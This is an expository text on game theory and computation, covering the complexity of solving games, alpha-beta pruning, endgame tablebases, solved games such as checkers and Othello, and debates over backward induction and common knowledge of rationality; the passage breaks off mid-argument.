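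*The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) studies both ways of measuring. In its basic example of a game with short rules, the players set the variables of a logical formula to true or false, one at a time. Player 1 wants the formula to be true and Player 2 wants it to be false. Suppose Player 1 sets *x*, Player 2 sets *y*, Player 1 sets *z*, and the formula is "(*x* or *y*) and (*z* is the same as *y*)". Player 1 wins by making *x* true and then copying Player 2's choice. So there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* that makes the formula true. A formula with 100 variables can fit on a page, but its game tree has 2¹⁰⁰ end points, or about 10³⁰.

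A depth-first search can solve this game with very little memory, because it stores only the current values of the variables and the results so far. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. In 1973 Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that we can translate every problem in PSPACE into a formula of this kind, so the game is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial-time method for solving the game would give one for every problem in PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Li and colleagues show that the problem stays in PSPACE for a much broader class of two-player games, including those with chance events, as long as the number of moves doesn't grow too fast with the length of the rules.

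Games differ from puzzles such as sudoku because they alternate between "there is" and "for every". The question in a sudoku is only whether there is a way to fill the grid, and anyone who finds one can show it in a few lines. A winning strategy in a game has to include an answer to every possible reply, so it can be almost as large as the game tree.

Some games with short rules are easy to solve. In one game of subtraction and scorekeeping in *Cumulative Games* (2020), the tree can grow exponentially, but a game that starts from the number *x* has only about *x*² different positions. A program that stores the positions it has already solved can therefore finish quickly.

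### Predicting a job market

PSPACE-completeness also arises in models of ordinary economic life, such as the job market in *Subgame Perfect Equilibria of Sequential Matching Games* (Kawase, Yamaguchi and Yokoi, 2018). Each firm has one position and offers it to one worker at a time. A worker must accept or refuse at once, and leaves the market after accepting. Everyone knows the order of the offers and everyone else's preferences.

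In their example, three research institutes hire in the order A, B, C:

| Institute | Offers its job to | | Researcher | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | | 1 | B to A |
| B | 2, then 1, then 3 | | 2 | C to B |
| C | 3, then 2 | | 3 | B to C |

Researcher 1 has to answer A's offer first, although she would rather work at B. If she refuses, B makes an offer to researcher 2, who would rather work at C. If he refused, B would make an offer to researcher 1, who would accept. Researcher 3 would then take the job at C, and researcher 2 would have nothing. Researcher 2 would therefore accept B's offer, which would leave researcher 1 with nothing, so she accepts A's offer.

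Once researcher 1 has left the market, researcher 2 can safely refuse B, because B's next offer goes to researcher 3, who accepts, and C is left for researcher 2. So whether researcher 2 should accept B's offer depends on whether researcher 1 is still looking for a job.

The strategies in such a game can be too long to write down, so Kawase and colleagues ask only whether the first worker accepts the first offer. The answer takes polynomial time to find if no firm lists more than two workers, or if no worker lists more than two firms. If both firms and workers may list three, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The proof uses small markets that behave like the logical operations "not", "or" and "and", connected to imitate formulas like the one above.

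In the easy cases, a shortcut avoids the tree. A matching is stable if no firm and worker would both prefer each other to their current matches. The shortcut finds the stable matching that workers like best, fixes the pair in it whose offer comes first, removes that pair from the market and repeats. In the example, every researcher has two possible employers, so the shortcut applies. The only stable matching is A with 1, B with 2 and C with 3, and the offer from A to 1 comes first, so we fix that pair. In the remaining market, the stable matching that the researchers like best pairs B with 3 and C with 2, as backward induction predicted.

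The final result isn't stable in the original market, because B and researcher 1 would both rather be matched with each other. Someone who controls the timetable can prevent this with an efficient method from Kawase and colleagues, which chooses an order of offers that makes the workers' favourite stable matching the equilibrium result, however long the lists are. The result of such a timetable is known in advance, even though predicting the result of an arbitrary timetable is PSPACE-hard.

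### Predicting traffic

Ismaili (2018), in *The Complexity of Sequential Routing Games*, finds similar difficulties on a road network. Each road is a queue that lets out one traveller per round. Travellers choose their next road at each junction, after seeing all earlier choices, and want to arrive as early as possible.

If the travellers at the front of their queues choose one after another in a fixed order, the game has perfect information, so backward induction guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Finding the routes travellers take in such an equilibrium needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. If the travellers choose at the same time and can't randomise, there may be no subgame perfect equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete.

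A single traveller might care less about equilibrium than about a guaranteed arrival time. Deciding whether she can arrive by a given round, whatever the others do, is also PSPACE-complete. With *n* travellers, even finding a strategy whose guaranteed delay is within a factor of √*n* of the best possible is PSPACE-hard.

### Games that can last exponentially long

A depth-first search needs little memory only if the game is short compared with the description of its rules. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an *n* × *n* board, leaving out the rule that ends a game after too many moves without progress, so the length of a game can grow exponentially with *n*. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. John Michael Robson proved the same for go, under the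 Japanese rules on repeated positions, and for checkers. Deciding whether White can force mate within a number of moves bounded by a fixed power of *n* is only PSPACE-complete.

It has been proved that no polynomial-time method can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem, while for PSPACE-complete problems this is only widely believed. But all these results are about how the work grows with the size of the board. They don't measure how hard it is to solve chess on the usual 8 × 8 board, since that is a single game with a single answer.

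A game can also be long because its rules set a large number of rounds, such as 1,000,000, which takes only a few digits to write. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study games of this kind in which each player tries to reach certain positions before time runs out. Backward induction finds a subgame perfect equilibrium in exponential time. They ask how hard it is to check proposed strategies written as small programs.

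Subgame perfection demands more than Nash equilibrium, but Rajasekaran and Vardi found that it is easier to check. Checking for subgame perfection is in PSPACE, whereas checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete. The one-deviation property may explain why, since it lets us test for subgame perfection by comparing the proposed strategies only with changes to a single move. A Nash equilibrium may include poor moves at points that play never reaches, so finding a better move there doesn't rule out an equilibrium. To check for one, we have to work out the most that each player could gain from the start by changing any number of moves, which can be as much work as solving the game.

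### What hidden information adds

A game with perfect information is easy to solve once you have the whole tree, but a game where players can't see everything may not be. Li and colleagues give an example based on colouring, which we can play with a map. An opponent picks two countries, possibly the same one twice, and shows one to each of two teammates. Each teammate names one of three colours without knowing what the other saw or said. They win if they name the same colour for the same country and different colours for neighbouring countries.

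For a map of 50 countries, the tree has only 22,500 end points, which a computer can search in an instant. But each teammate needs a list that fixes a colour for every country, and the two lists have to agree. There are 3⁵⁰ possible lists, or about 7 × 10²³. The team can guarantee a win exactly when three colours are enough to colour the map so that no two neighbours match. Deciding whether it can is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. If a team game like this one is given only as a short set of rules, the problem becomes complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP in which a solution may be exponentially long.

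Allowing a player to randomise can make the best plan easier to compute. In a zero-sum card game where both players remember everything they have seen and done, finding the best plan without randomising is NP-hard, even given the whole game tree. If the plan may randomise, we can write the problem as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and solve it in polynomial time.

That method doesn't extend to three or more players with arbitrary interests. For these games, Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form*, studies several conditions stricter than subgame perfection, including sequential equilibrium and Selten's test with small mistakes. Equilibria that meet these conditions can involve irrational probabilities, which a computer can't write out in full, so we have to accept approximations. An "almost"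 equilibrium is a set of strategies that meets the conditions to within a small tolerance. In an almost subgame perfect equilibrium, for example, no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy in any subgame.

Etessami proves that finding almost equilibria of these stricter kinds is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, which we can reach by following a path from a known starting point, though the path may be exponentially long. Finding an almost Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-complete when three players each choose once, simultaneously, so by this measure the stricter conditions and the many moves of a sequential game don't make the problem harder.

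An almost equilibrium can be far from any true one unless the tolerance is extremely small. Finding probabilities close to those of a true equilibrium is complete for another class, FIXPₐ. This class covers approximating fixed points of continuous functions built from basic arithmetic, maximums and minimums. A fixed point is a point that the function maps to itself.

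## Ways to cut the cost: pruning, stored positions and limited lookahead

Chess programs play far better than people, although no computer can search the whole game tree. Some of their shortcuts, such as pruning and storing positions, save work without changing the result. Limited lookahead saves much more, but it replaces continuation values with estimates, so the program can choose the wrong move.

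### Skipping branches that can't change the result

Alpha-beta pruning is a shortcut for games between two players with opposed interests. In the tree below, each number is what Player 1 gets and Player 2 loses.

```
Player 1 --- L --- Player 2 --- L --- Player 1 --- L --- 5
         |                  |                  +-- R --- 3
         |                  |
         |                  +-- R --- Player 1 --- L --- 8
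         |                                     +-- R --- 1
         |
         +-- R --- Player 2 --- L --- Player 1 --- L --- 4
                            |                  +-- R --- 2
                            |
                            +-- R --- Player 1 --- L --- 9

+-- R --- 7
```

The program works through the tree from top to bottom:

- After L, L, Player 1 would take the 5. If she opens with L, Player 2 can therefore hold her to 5.
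- After L, R, the first end point gives her 8. She would get at least that much here, so Player 2 would avoid this branch, and the program can skip the end point worth 1. Opening with L is worth 5.
- After R, L, she would take the 4. If she opens with R, Player 2 can hold her to 4, which is less than the 5 she gets from L. The program can skip everything after R, R, including the 9.

Player 1 should open with L, and the program has looked at only five of the eight end points. As it searches, it tracks *α*, the highest payoff Player 1 can already guarantee herself, and *β*, the lowest payoff Player 2 can already hold her to. It stops examining moves at one of Player 1's decision points as soon as it finds a move worth *β* or more, and at one of Player 2's as soon as it finds a move worth *α* or less.

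The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it tries R before L everywhere in this tree, it has to look at all eight end points.

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed the method in 1975. In the best case, it examines *b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1 end points of a tree with *b* moves per turn and *d* turns, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. To prove that Player 1 can get the value, we need one good move for her at each turn but every reply by Player 2, so the tree branches only on his turns. To prove that she can't get more, we need all of her moves but only one good reply to each, so the tree branches only on her turns. The two proofs share one end point, so we subtract 1 to avoid counting it twice. In our tree, this gives 4 + 2 − 1 = 5.

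A perfectly ordered search examines about *b*^(*d*/2) end points, so it can look twice as far ahead for the same work. For the rough estimate of chess in the previous section, this reduces 10¹⁵⁴ end points to about 10⁷⁷, which is still far too many. Perfect order would require knowing the best moves in advance. Programs approximate it by using a quick, shallow search to decide which moves to try first.

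Pruning gives the correct value for the opening position but less information about the rest of the tree. After L, R, the program has found that Player 1 can get 8 but has not checked whether her other move is better. The strategies it finds form a Nash equilibrium, but they might not be subgame perfect.

With three or more players, an outcome that Player 2 likes can also be good for Player 1. Suppose Player 1 can already get 4, and Player 2's first reply in the next branch leads to payoffs of (1, 3, 6). If they were the only players and had opposed interests, the program could skip the rest of the branch. With a third player, Player 2's other reply might lead to (6, 4, 0), which they both prefer, so the program has to check it.

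Some pruning is possible if payoffs are never negative and always add up to a fixed total, say 10. If one of Player 2's replies gave him 7, Player 1 would get at most 3 whichever reply Player 2 chose, and the program could skip the rest. But three players usually share the total more evenly, so this kind of bound seldom helps.

Korf's study of multi-player pruning also shows that such a bound works only between a player and the one who moves directly before them. Further down the tree, an outcome that Player 1 would never allow can still affect which other outcome Player 2 chooses, so the program can't ignore it. In the average case Korf analysed, the work grows as fast with depth as it would without pruning.

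### Storing positions

Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) estimates that Othello has about 10⁵⁸ possible games but only about 10²⁸ possible positions. If a program stores each position's value when it first works it out, it can look the value up whenever another order of moves leads there. The tree then becomes a smaller network in which each position appears once.

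Storing positions takes memory, and large games have far too many positions to store them all. The method can also give wrong answers if the rules depend on how the players reached a position. In checkers, for example, repeating a position can lead to a draw, so the same arrangement of pieces can have different values depending on the earlier moves. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) had to develop an improved method for *Checkers Is Solved* because a standard search can wrongly mark such positions as draws.

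Go has a similar problem. Under positional superko, no player may recreate an earlier board position, so the legal moves depend on the whole game so far. Earlier programs used alpha-beta search to solve the 5 × 5 board and most rectangular boards of up to 30 points under a simpler rule. Those results may not hold under superko, and *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) solves the 4 × 7 board again from scratch to check.

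Storing one value per position assumes that players make the same choice there however they reached it. In games with more than two players, this can miss equilibria in which an indifferent player's choice depends on the earlier moves.

### Working backward from finished positions

Retrograde analysis starts with finished positions instead of the opening. It applies Kalmár's two rules: a position is won if some move leads to one that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. A small game shows how this works:

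| Position | Possible moves | Result for the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, the game is over | Lost |
| B | To A | Won |
| C | To B | Lost |
| D | To C or E | Won |
| E | To B or F | Draw |
| F | To E | Draw |

We start by marking A as lost. This makes B won, which makes C lost, which makes D won. No rule then applies to E or F, so both are draws. At E, a player avoids B by moving to F, and the opponent has to move back to E. A simple forward search would repeat this loop forever.

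In chess, programmers build a separate table for each combination of pieces. A capture leads to a table with fewer pieces, so they build the smallest tables first. A pawn that crosses the board turns into another piece, so among tables with the same number of pieces, they start with those that have the fewest pawns. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess, describes an eight-piece ending with four pawns that requires 175 eight-piece tables. Programmers would need only 8 if they assumed that pawns always become queens, but some of the values would then be wrong.

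According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man made the first free tables for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including kings. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* gives their size as more than 18 terabytes, compared with about 140 terabytes for an earlier set from 2012.

Chess has about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight. In February 2026, Lichess published tables for the 1.3 percent of eight-piece positions in which at least one white and one black pawn stand in each other's way. About half of the eight-piece endings in actual games are of this kind. One arose in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, where Garry Kasparov could have drawn only by moving his bishop to the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this, and the tables now confirm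 it.

Lichess doesn't expect complete eight-piece tables soon, and the people who build them disagree about how long they would take. Koistinen (2026) estimated in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* that the calculation would take about three years with 150 large hard disks. De Man replied that this was far too optimistic and that a single machine like his would need many decades. At a month each, the 792 tables with exactly one pawn would take more than 60 years.

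Another chess rule that depends on earlier moves lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The new eight-piece tables don't account for this rule, so a position they list as won may be a draw in a real game.

### Games that programs have solved

Solving a game can mean several things:

| Type of solution | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result of perfect play from the start, but not necessarily how to achieve it |
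| Weak | Also a strategy for each player that achieves this result from the start |
| Semi-strong | Also the best reply after any mistakes by one player, as long as the other has made none |
| Strong | The value of every position that players can reach |

The first player can win the board game Hex, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. The strategies in a weak solution form a Nash equilibrium. A strong solution gives a best move in every position, so its strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

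Checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, has been weakly solved, and perfect play ends in a draw. Schaeffer and colleagues used retrograde analysis to build tables of all 3.9 × 10¹³ positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in the tables, which took about 10¹⁴ further evaluations. They estimated that even perfectly ordered alpha-beta search would have needed about 10²¹ evaluations without the tables, and that tables for the whole game would have needed about 10¹⁸ bytes.

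They also needed proofs for only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves. More than 100 of these lead to positions that others also reach, and pruning rules out most of the rest. For one of Black's first moves, they proved that White has a reply leading to a draw. For White's six other replies, they only had to show that Black gets at least a draw, since White then has no reason to prefer them.

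Othello also ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Takizawa listed 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves and predicted their results. If the predictions for just 2,587 of them were correct, the game had to be a draw. To check those predictions, Takizawa solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

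This is a weak solution, so Takizawa's program never loses but may fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) addresses this problem for a smaller 6 × 6 board. An attempt to find a strong solution for that board ran out of storage after more than 4 × 10¹² positions.

| Game | Positions | Result of perfect play | Best solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | about 4.5 × 10¹² | First player wins | Strong |
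| Checkers | about 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw | Weak |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | Draw | Weak |
| Chess | between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ | Unknown | None |

*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) shows that an ordinary computer can now solve Connect-Four completely. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) still lists checkers and Othello as only weakly solved. Chess was still unsolved in September 2026, when Dornbusch reported Musk's prediction that it would one day be completely solved (*Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, 2026). Takizawa thinks chess may be the next major game to be weakly solved, but that this might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

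### Estimates in place of the rest of the tree

A program that can't search to the end of a game can stop after a fixed number of turns and estimate the value of each position there. In chess, a simple estimate counts the pieces on each side. Claude Shannon described this approach in 1950. He distinguished programs that search ahead before estimating from programs that estimate only the current position.

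Let *e*(*x*) be the estimate for a position *x*, and let *vₖ*(*x*) be its value after a search of *k* turns:

- If *x* is an end point, *vₖ*(*x*) is the actual payoff.
- If *k* = 0, *vₖ*(*x*) = *e*(*x*).
- Otherwise, *vₖ*(*x*) is the largest *vₖ₋₁* among the next positions if Player 1 moves, or the smallest if Player 2 moves.

In a two-player game with opposed interests, the largest error in the estimates doesn't grow as values are passed up the tree. If every estimate is within *ε* of the true value, so is every maximum or minimum computed from them. The program may overestimate the move it chooses by *ε* and underestimate the best move by *ε*, so the chosen move is at most 2*ε* worse than the best one.

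Even so, a small error can change the decision. In the alpha-beta tree, if the program estimates the 4 after R, L, L as 5.5, opening with R looks better than opening with L, and Player 1 gets 4 instead of 5. Estimating the 9 as 100 would not change her move, because Player 2 would never let her reach it.

An error can also become more or less likely at each turn. Suppose a player has two moves, each of which wins or loses, and the program gets each one wrong with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the other:

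| What the two moves really lead to | Correct value | Chance that the program gets the value wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both lose | Loss | 19% |
| One wins and one loses | Win | 9% |
| Both win | Win | 1% |

If a player has two moves and both lose, one mistaken estimate is enough to make the position look won, whereas if both win, both estimates must be wrong to make it look lost. Searching deeper therefore doesn't make every value more reliable, although it usually helps in practice because the search covers more of the actual consequences.

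Schaeffer and colleagues defend their proof with a related argument. They say that a wrong value for a single position forty moves into the game would be very unlikely to change the result for the starting position. This argument is weaker for a programming fault that affects many positions at once, so they also ran consistency checks, and some of their calculations have been independently confirmed.

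With three or more players, even the 2*ε* limit fails. In the three-player game of the second section, Player 3 chooses between (2, 5, 7) and (6, 6, 6) after R, R. If the program estimates Player 3's payoff in the second outcome as 7.5 instead of 6, it predicts the wrong choice. Player 1 then expects 6 but gets 2, so an error of 1.5 in Player 3's payoff causes an error of 4 in Player 1's.

Estimates can't make the result wrong if a program uses them only to decide what to examine first. In the checkers project, the program at first treated every position with a high enough estimate as a win. It then raised the threshold step by step until only proven wins counted. Takizawa found that much of the work on Othello went into positions where one side seemed clearly ahead. Accepting estimates for those positions would have saved time, but the result would no longer have been a proof.

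### Learned estimates and sampling

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces how game programs moved away from hand-written estimates. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined such estimates with deep search. The same approach worked poorly in Go, where a better method appeared in 2006.

The new method, Monte Carlo tree search, plays many sample games from the current position and averages their results. If every move in those games were random, this would repeat the mistake of averaging over an opponent's choices. In the alpha-beta tree, the end points average 4.25 after L and 5.5 after R, so R would score higher under random play, although L is better.

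Monte Carlo tree search reduces this problem by sampling a move more often when it has done well for the player making it. After R, Player 2 does better by replying with L, so more and more samples follow that reply and the average falls towards 4. With a limited number of samples, the search can still miss an important move that a full search to the same depth would find.

AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, combined this kind of search with neural networks, which learn from examples. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Programs of this type can learn by playing against themselves and using the results to improve their estimates. A later program, MuZero, also learned to predict the effects of moves, so its search didn't need the rules of the game.

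Good estimates can make exact values less useful in practice. In the 2026 forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a participant reported 50,000 fast games between two copies of the chess program Stockfish, one of which could use tables of exact values for positions with up to six pieces. The copy without the tables scored 49.8 percent, and the difference was within the margin of error.

Hidden information makes limited lookahead harder. When a poker player holds two kings, her search has to cover every hand she might hold from her opponent's point of view, because her opponent doesn't know that she has the kings. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, trained a program to group similar situations so that it had fewer to search. In large games without chance events, it won up to 80 percent of its games against a program that learned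 a strategy but didn't look ahead.

### Thinking on a clock

A player with limited time may choose the best move without being able to show it is the best. Seven examines this difference in games like chess, where each player has a clock that runs only on their own turn. Both players can think while either clock runs, so a player who thinks longer also gives her opponent more time to prepare.

Suppose Player 1 can play safe for a payoff of 0 or take a risk. If she takes the risk, Player 2 has several replies. All but the last give her 1, and the last gives her −1. Player 2 would choose the last reply, so by backward induction she should play safe.

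But suppose she can examine only one reply per unit of time, in order, and she runs out of time before she reaches the last one. Every reply she has examined favours the risky move. Playing safe is still optimal, and she can still choose it, but she hasn't had time to work out that it is.

In a numerical example, thinking also determines which moves the players can make. Player 1 can play safe and get 0, or prepare an attack, which gives her 1 unless Player 2 finds the defence, in which case she gets at most 0.

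She has four periods left on her clock, and he has one. She needs 4 units of preparation to attack and gains 2 in each period that she thinks. He needs 4 units to defend. He gains 1 in each period that she thinks and 1 more on his own turn.

| Periods Player 1 thinks | Her preparation | His preparation when he replies | Her best payoff if she then moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
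| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

She should think for exactly two periods and then attack, because she needs that long to get ready and her opponent will be ready if she waits longer. We can find this answer by ordinary backward induction if we treat "think for one more period" as another move and both players can see how prepared the other is. The game still ends, because each decision uses up clock time or one of the remaining moves. If preparation didn't affect which moves were available, she would gain nothing by waiting.

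Seven also covers when a player can be certain of having enough time to check a risky move. Suppose Player 2 has *N* possible replies, and both players start with no preparation and examine *r* replies per period. Player 2 can also think on his own turn, so he can find a reply that Player 1 hasn't checked unless she has checked all *N*. With *T* periods, she can guarantee an answer only if *N* is at most *rT*.

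For example, if she can check two replies per period and has four periods, she can check eight replies. If there are nine, she may still find one early that defeats the risky move, which would prove that she should play safe. But if the first eight all favour the risk, she has to move without knowing whether the ninth does too.

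## What players must believe about each other for the prediction to hold

Even with unlimited time to calculate, a player using backward induction must assume that each later player will choose according to their own payoffs and will expect everyone who moves after them to do the same. This assumption seems reasonable in a short game, but in a longer one it can lead to a prediction that few people believe. Game theorists have argued since the 1980s about whether rational players would act on that prediction.

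### Three games that unravel

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Each arrow below means "continue", and the payoffs under each decision are what the players get if the game stops there.

```
   1        2        3        4        5        6
  P1 ----> P2 ----> P1 ----> P2 ----> P1 ----> P2 ----> (6, 5)
   |        |        |        |        |        |
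(1, 0)   (0, 2)   (3, 1)   (2, 4)   (5, 3)   (4, 6)
```

We work back from decision 6:

| Decision | Who chooses | Gets by stopping | Gets by continuing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Player 2 | 6 | 5 | Stop |
| 5 | Player 1 | 5 | 4 | Stop |
| 4 | Player 2 | 4 | 3 | Stop |
| 3 | Player 1 | 3 | 2 | Stop |
| 2 | Player 2 | 2 | 1 | Stop |
| 1 | Player 1 | 1 | 0 | Stop |

Player 1 stops at once and the payoffs are (1, 0), although both players would get more if the game ended at decision 3 or later. Rosenthal (1981) introduced the game in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. Its name comes from longer versions with a hundred decisions. In experiments, people rarely stop at once.

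The same reasoning predicts that two players will always defect if they repeat the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times. Suppose they play ten rounds with the payoffs from the first section, choosing simultaneously in each. Both defect in round ten, whatever has happened before, because there are no later rounds. Their choices in round nine therefore can't affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and so on back to round one. Each gets 10 in total, but would have got 20 if both had always cooperated.

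Dropping subgame perfection doesn't change the prediction. Kamiński notes that Nash equilibrium also leads to defection in every round. In the centipede game, Player 1 stops at once in every Nash equilibrium.

Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox, from 1978, repeats the entry game. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. One town at a time, a local firm decides whether to enter the market, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. With the payoffs used above, the chain gets 2 in a town where the local firm stays out, 1 where the firm enters and the chain accommodates it, and −1 where the firm enters and they fight.

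The chain has nobody left to deter in town 20, so it accommodates. A fight in town 19 therefore can't influence town 20, so the chain accommodates in town 19 as well. By backward induction, all 20 firms enter and the chain earns 20. But if it fought the first three entrants and this scared off the other 17, it would earn −3 + 34 = 31. Even if it had to fight six times before the rest stayed away, it would earn 22. Selten accepted the backward argument as logically correct but wrote that in the chain's place he would try deterrence.

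### Aumann's theorem

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. This theorem is the best-known defence of the backward argument. Apt and Simon set out the definitions behind the theorem.

Aumann starts with a set of possible states, each specifying every player's complete strategy. A player can't always tell which state is the true one, so Aumann groups together the states that look the same to her.

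- She knows a claim if it holds in every state of the group she is in. She always knows her own strategy.
- She is rational if, at each of her decision points, there is no other strategy that she knows would give her more from there on.
- Rationality is common knowledge if everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

A player can be rational in this sense while choosing a risky or foolish strategy, as long as she doesn't know that another would do better. The standard is still demanding because it applies at every decision point, including those she knows play will never reach. Aumann calls rationality at every decision point substantive rationality.

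The theorem applies to every finite game with perfect information in which no player is ever indifferent between two end points when her own choice could determine which is reached. In such a game, whenever rationality is common knowledge, every player's strategy is the backward-induction one.

In the centipede game, the proof starts at decision 6, where Player 2 knows that he would get 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing. He is rational, so he would stop. Player 1 knows that he is rational, and therefore knows that at decision 5 she would get 5 by stopping and 4 by continuing. She is rational too, so she would stop. Player 2 knows all of this about her, so he would stop at decision 4, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier decision.

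For other games, we assume that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction move at every point after *x*. If something is common knowledge, every player knows that it is. The player who moves at *x* therefore knows that rationality is common knowledge, so she knows what would follow each of her moves. If her strategy included any move at *x* other than the backward-induction move, she would know of a better one, so she would not be rational.

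Each step back uses one more layer of knowledge. For Player 1 to stop at decision 1, she must know that Player 2 knows that she knows that he knows that she knows that he is rational. A six-move game therefore needs five layers instead of infinitely many. Balkenborg and Winter's *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* shows that players only need to know that the others are rational at later decision points, whatever they think about earlier ones.

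Aumann's theorem is useful only if rationality can be common knowledge, and Apt and Simon describe a simple case in which it is. Because there is only one possible state, everyone knows everything about it, including that every player's strategy is the backward-induction one. Capretta checked the theorem with the proof checker Coq in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*.

### A move that contradicts the theory

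Suppose Player 1 continues at decision 1, although Player 2 had used backward recursion to predict that she would stop. Player 2 now has to choose. The same reasoning implies that he should stop, because she would stop at decision 3, but it has already failed to predict her first move, so it is unclear why he should still trust it.

What he should do depends on how he explains her move:

| His explanation | What he expects at decision 3 | His best choice |
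|---|---|---|
| She made a slip and won't make another | She stops | Stop, for 2 |
| She is someone who continues | She continues | Continue, and stop at decision 4 for 4 |
| She is rational and expected him to continue | She stops | Stop, for 2 |

Suppose he isn't sure, and let *q* be the probability that she continues at decision 3. By continuing he gets 1 if she stops there, and 4 if she doesn't, for an average of 1 + 3*q*. This is more than 2 if *q* is above 1/3.

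Player 1 can make the same calculation before she moves. If she continues and he does too, she can stop at decision 3 and get 3. She should continue if she thinks the chance that he will continue is above 1/3. Continuing may then be rational for her because it would make him doubt that she is rational. Rosenthal had already recommended that players treat such games as one-person decision problems, by assigning a probability to every later choice and working backward with those probabilities.

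Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward-induction strategies after someone had departed from the predicted path. If so, the prediction for the start of the game loses its support, because it depends on what players would do after such a departure.

Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, shows that in some games rationality can't remain common belief throughout every possible play. In the centipede game, for example, if rationality were common belief at decision 1, Player 1 would expect Player 2 to stop at decision 2. Continuing would then give Player 1 a payoff of 0 instead of 1, so it wouldn't be rational. If she continues anyway, either she is not rational or rationality was not common belief when she moved. Reny argues that once rationality is no longer common belief, a player can have good reasons to depart from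 subgame perfection, even if everyone believed in everyone's rationality at the start.

Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that anyone can consult to find the rational decision in any situation. He asks whether its recommendations could ever differ from backward induction. If the book recommended that Player 1 stop, a reader at decision 2 would know that she had ignored it, and the book would then have to contain advice on how to play against such a person.

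Cristina Bicchieri argued in 1989 that players can know too much for the backward argument to work. Player 2 needs four layers of knowledge to conclude that he should stop at decision 2. If he also knows that Player 1 has the five layers she needs, he can deduce that she stops at decision 1, which contradicts his having to move. Limited knowledge therefore supports the prediction, but common knowledge makes the theory inconsistent at any decision it says players won't reach. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists her among several theorists who regard common knowledge of rationality as problematic or inconsistent in sequential games.

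*The Backward Induction Paradox* (Pettit and Sugden, 1989) applies the objection to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The backward argument works only if the players would keep believing each other rational whatever happened, but either can end that belief by cooperating. In the ten-round game, a player who cooperates in round one while the other defects gets 0 instead of 1. If this persuades the other player that she will cooperate as long as he does, he has a reason to cooperate for a while. Each round of mutual cooperation brings her 2 instead of 1, so after two such rounds she has gained more than she lost in round one.

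### What "if she had continued" means

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker agreed with the critics and proved his own theorem. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* describes a discussion in which Aumann stated that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker then stated that it does not. They appeared to be using the same definitions, and both had correct proofs.

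The following game shows how this is possible:

```
   1        2        3
  P1 ----> P2 ----> P1 ----> (3, 3)
   |        |        |
(2, 2)   (1, 1)   (0, 0)
```

Under backward induction, both players continue at every decision and each gets 3. Now suppose that Player 1 stops at decision 1 but would continue at decision 3, that Player 2 would stop at decision 2, and that both players know all of this.

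Player 2 is not rational by Aumann's definition. He knows that Player 1 would continue at decision 3, so he knows that he would get 3 by continuing and only 1 by stopping.

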